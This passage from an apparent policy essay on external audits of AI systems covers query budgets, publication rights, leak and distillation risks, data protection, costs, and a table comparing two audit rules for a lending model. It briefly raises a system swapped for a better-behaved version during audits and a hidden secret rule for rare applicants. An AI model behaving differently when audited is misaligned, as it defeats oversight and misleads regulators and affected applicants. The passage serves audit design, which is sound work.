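A regulator who adopted one of these proposals would still have to set a query budget and say whether the auditor may train a surrogate. If the rule promised only "API access", the auditor could have every technical feature she needed and still face a rate limit or a ban on training.

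An auditor would also need the right to publish her findings. Bucknall and Trager note that researchers who receive sensitive information in confidence may be unable to publish results that rely on it. Suppose a company voluntarily gives an auditor internal data, then redacts the most informative evidence from her report because it could help competitors. Her judgement is better informed, but her readers have to take much of it on trust.

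### Developers' objections

Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. The British think tank RUSI published the report, which drew on 39 experts, with Google's support. One of its examples of a leak is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

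Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would prevent a leak like LLaMA's. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could still carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly recruit from competitors.

Copying is harder to prevent because an outsider can do it with ordinary queries. Hurel and colleagues count distillation through systematic querying as a form of model theft. It is unclear how much each intermediate form of access adds to the risk, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a research question.

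The risk that an audit will let someone copy a model depends on the model. An audit of 50,000 queries is about 0.03% of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, and one-word hiring decisions would teach a rival almost nothing about coding. The risk is greater for a lender that uses a logistic regression with 20 inputs, because 21 exact scores are enough to work out the whole rule. If the lender hid the scores, copying the rule would still take only several hundred or a few thousand queries. Technical limits strict enough to protect such a model would also prevent a useful audit, unless the auditor needed only to measure a gap between groups and could use comparison queries. A contract that forbids the auditor to sell or share the surrogate is a better safeguard. Financial auditors already work under similar confidentiality rules.

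Access can also expose personal data. Training data may contain it, and Hurel and colleagues cite work that recovered some of GPT-2's training data from the model. Cen and Alur note that European data protection law requires access to personal data to be necessary and proportionate. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by querying the system with invented applicants, and can examine real training data in a secure room instead of taking a copy.

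Audits also take a company's time and money. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a single contact person to reduce the burden on staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two.

Queries would be a tiny part of that cost. At the same illustrative token prices as before, 50,000 one-word hiring decisions would cost about $250, or $1,500 with reasoning. A company would therefore save little by keeping the query budget small.

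### Two rules compared

Suppose one law lets an auditor send 1,000 queries to a lender's live system, which returns only "approve" or "refuse". Another lets her send 50,000 queries to a frozen version, which also returns an exact score. The table shows what she could learn about each question if she spent her whole budget on it. It assumes two groups of equal size in her sample, approval rates near 50%, and a system that always gives the same answer to the same input.

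| Audit question | 1,000 label-only queries, live system | 50,000 scored queries, frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| Would this applicant's result change if only her sex changed? | Yes or no, from 2 queries | The same, plus any change in her score |
| How large is the gap in approval rates? | Within 6.2 percentage points | Within 0.9 points |
| Does sex ever change a decision, if it does so for 0.27% of applicants? | 74% chance of finding a case | About 68 cases expected |
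| What is the rule, if it is linear with 20 inputs? | A close approximation, from several hundred queries | The exact rule, from 21 queries |
| What is the rule, if it is a neural network with about 2,200 weights? | A poor copy | A nearly perfect copy, from about 11,000 queries |
| Which pairs of 25 conditions have a combined effect? | Only effects that change a decision | All pairs, for one baseline applicant, from 326 queries |
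| Is a surrogate at least 99% faithful for a group that makes up 1% of applicants? | No answer, with only about 10 members in a random sample | An answer from about 30,000 random queries, if no disagreements appear |
| Does the system treat one applicant in a million by a secret rule? | 0.1% chance of sending such an applicant | 5% chance |

Scores and additional queries help answer different questions. With 1,000 scored queries, the auditor could still solve the linear rule and test every pair of conditions, but her estimate of the approval gap would be no more precise than with the same number of labels. With 50,000 label-only queries, she could estimate the gap precisely but could miss differences between applicants who are both approved.

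An audit with only 1,000 queries could leave a legal case undecided. Suppose the law allows a gap of at most 5 points and the auditor measures 4. The true gap could be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points. Cen and Alur point out that the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The lender passes if the law presumes compliance, but fails if the lender has to prove it. With 50,000 queries, the range is 3.1 to 4.9 points, and the lender passes either way.

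The larger budget is useful only if the auditor can use it in time. At the rate Wang and colleagues queried chat products, 50,000 queries would take almost six weeks, longer than the 20 business days in Charnock and colleagues' first two levels. At ten queries a second, they would take 83 minutes.

If the auditor sends her 1,000 queries to the live system through an ordinary customer account, she sees the decisions that customers get, though the lender may update the model halfway through. The frozen version stays the same, but the lender could have replaced it for customers or supplied a better-behaved model for the audit. The second law should therefore let her send at least 300 of her queries through the ordinary product, which is enough to certify a disagreement rate below 1% if every decision matches the frozen version's.
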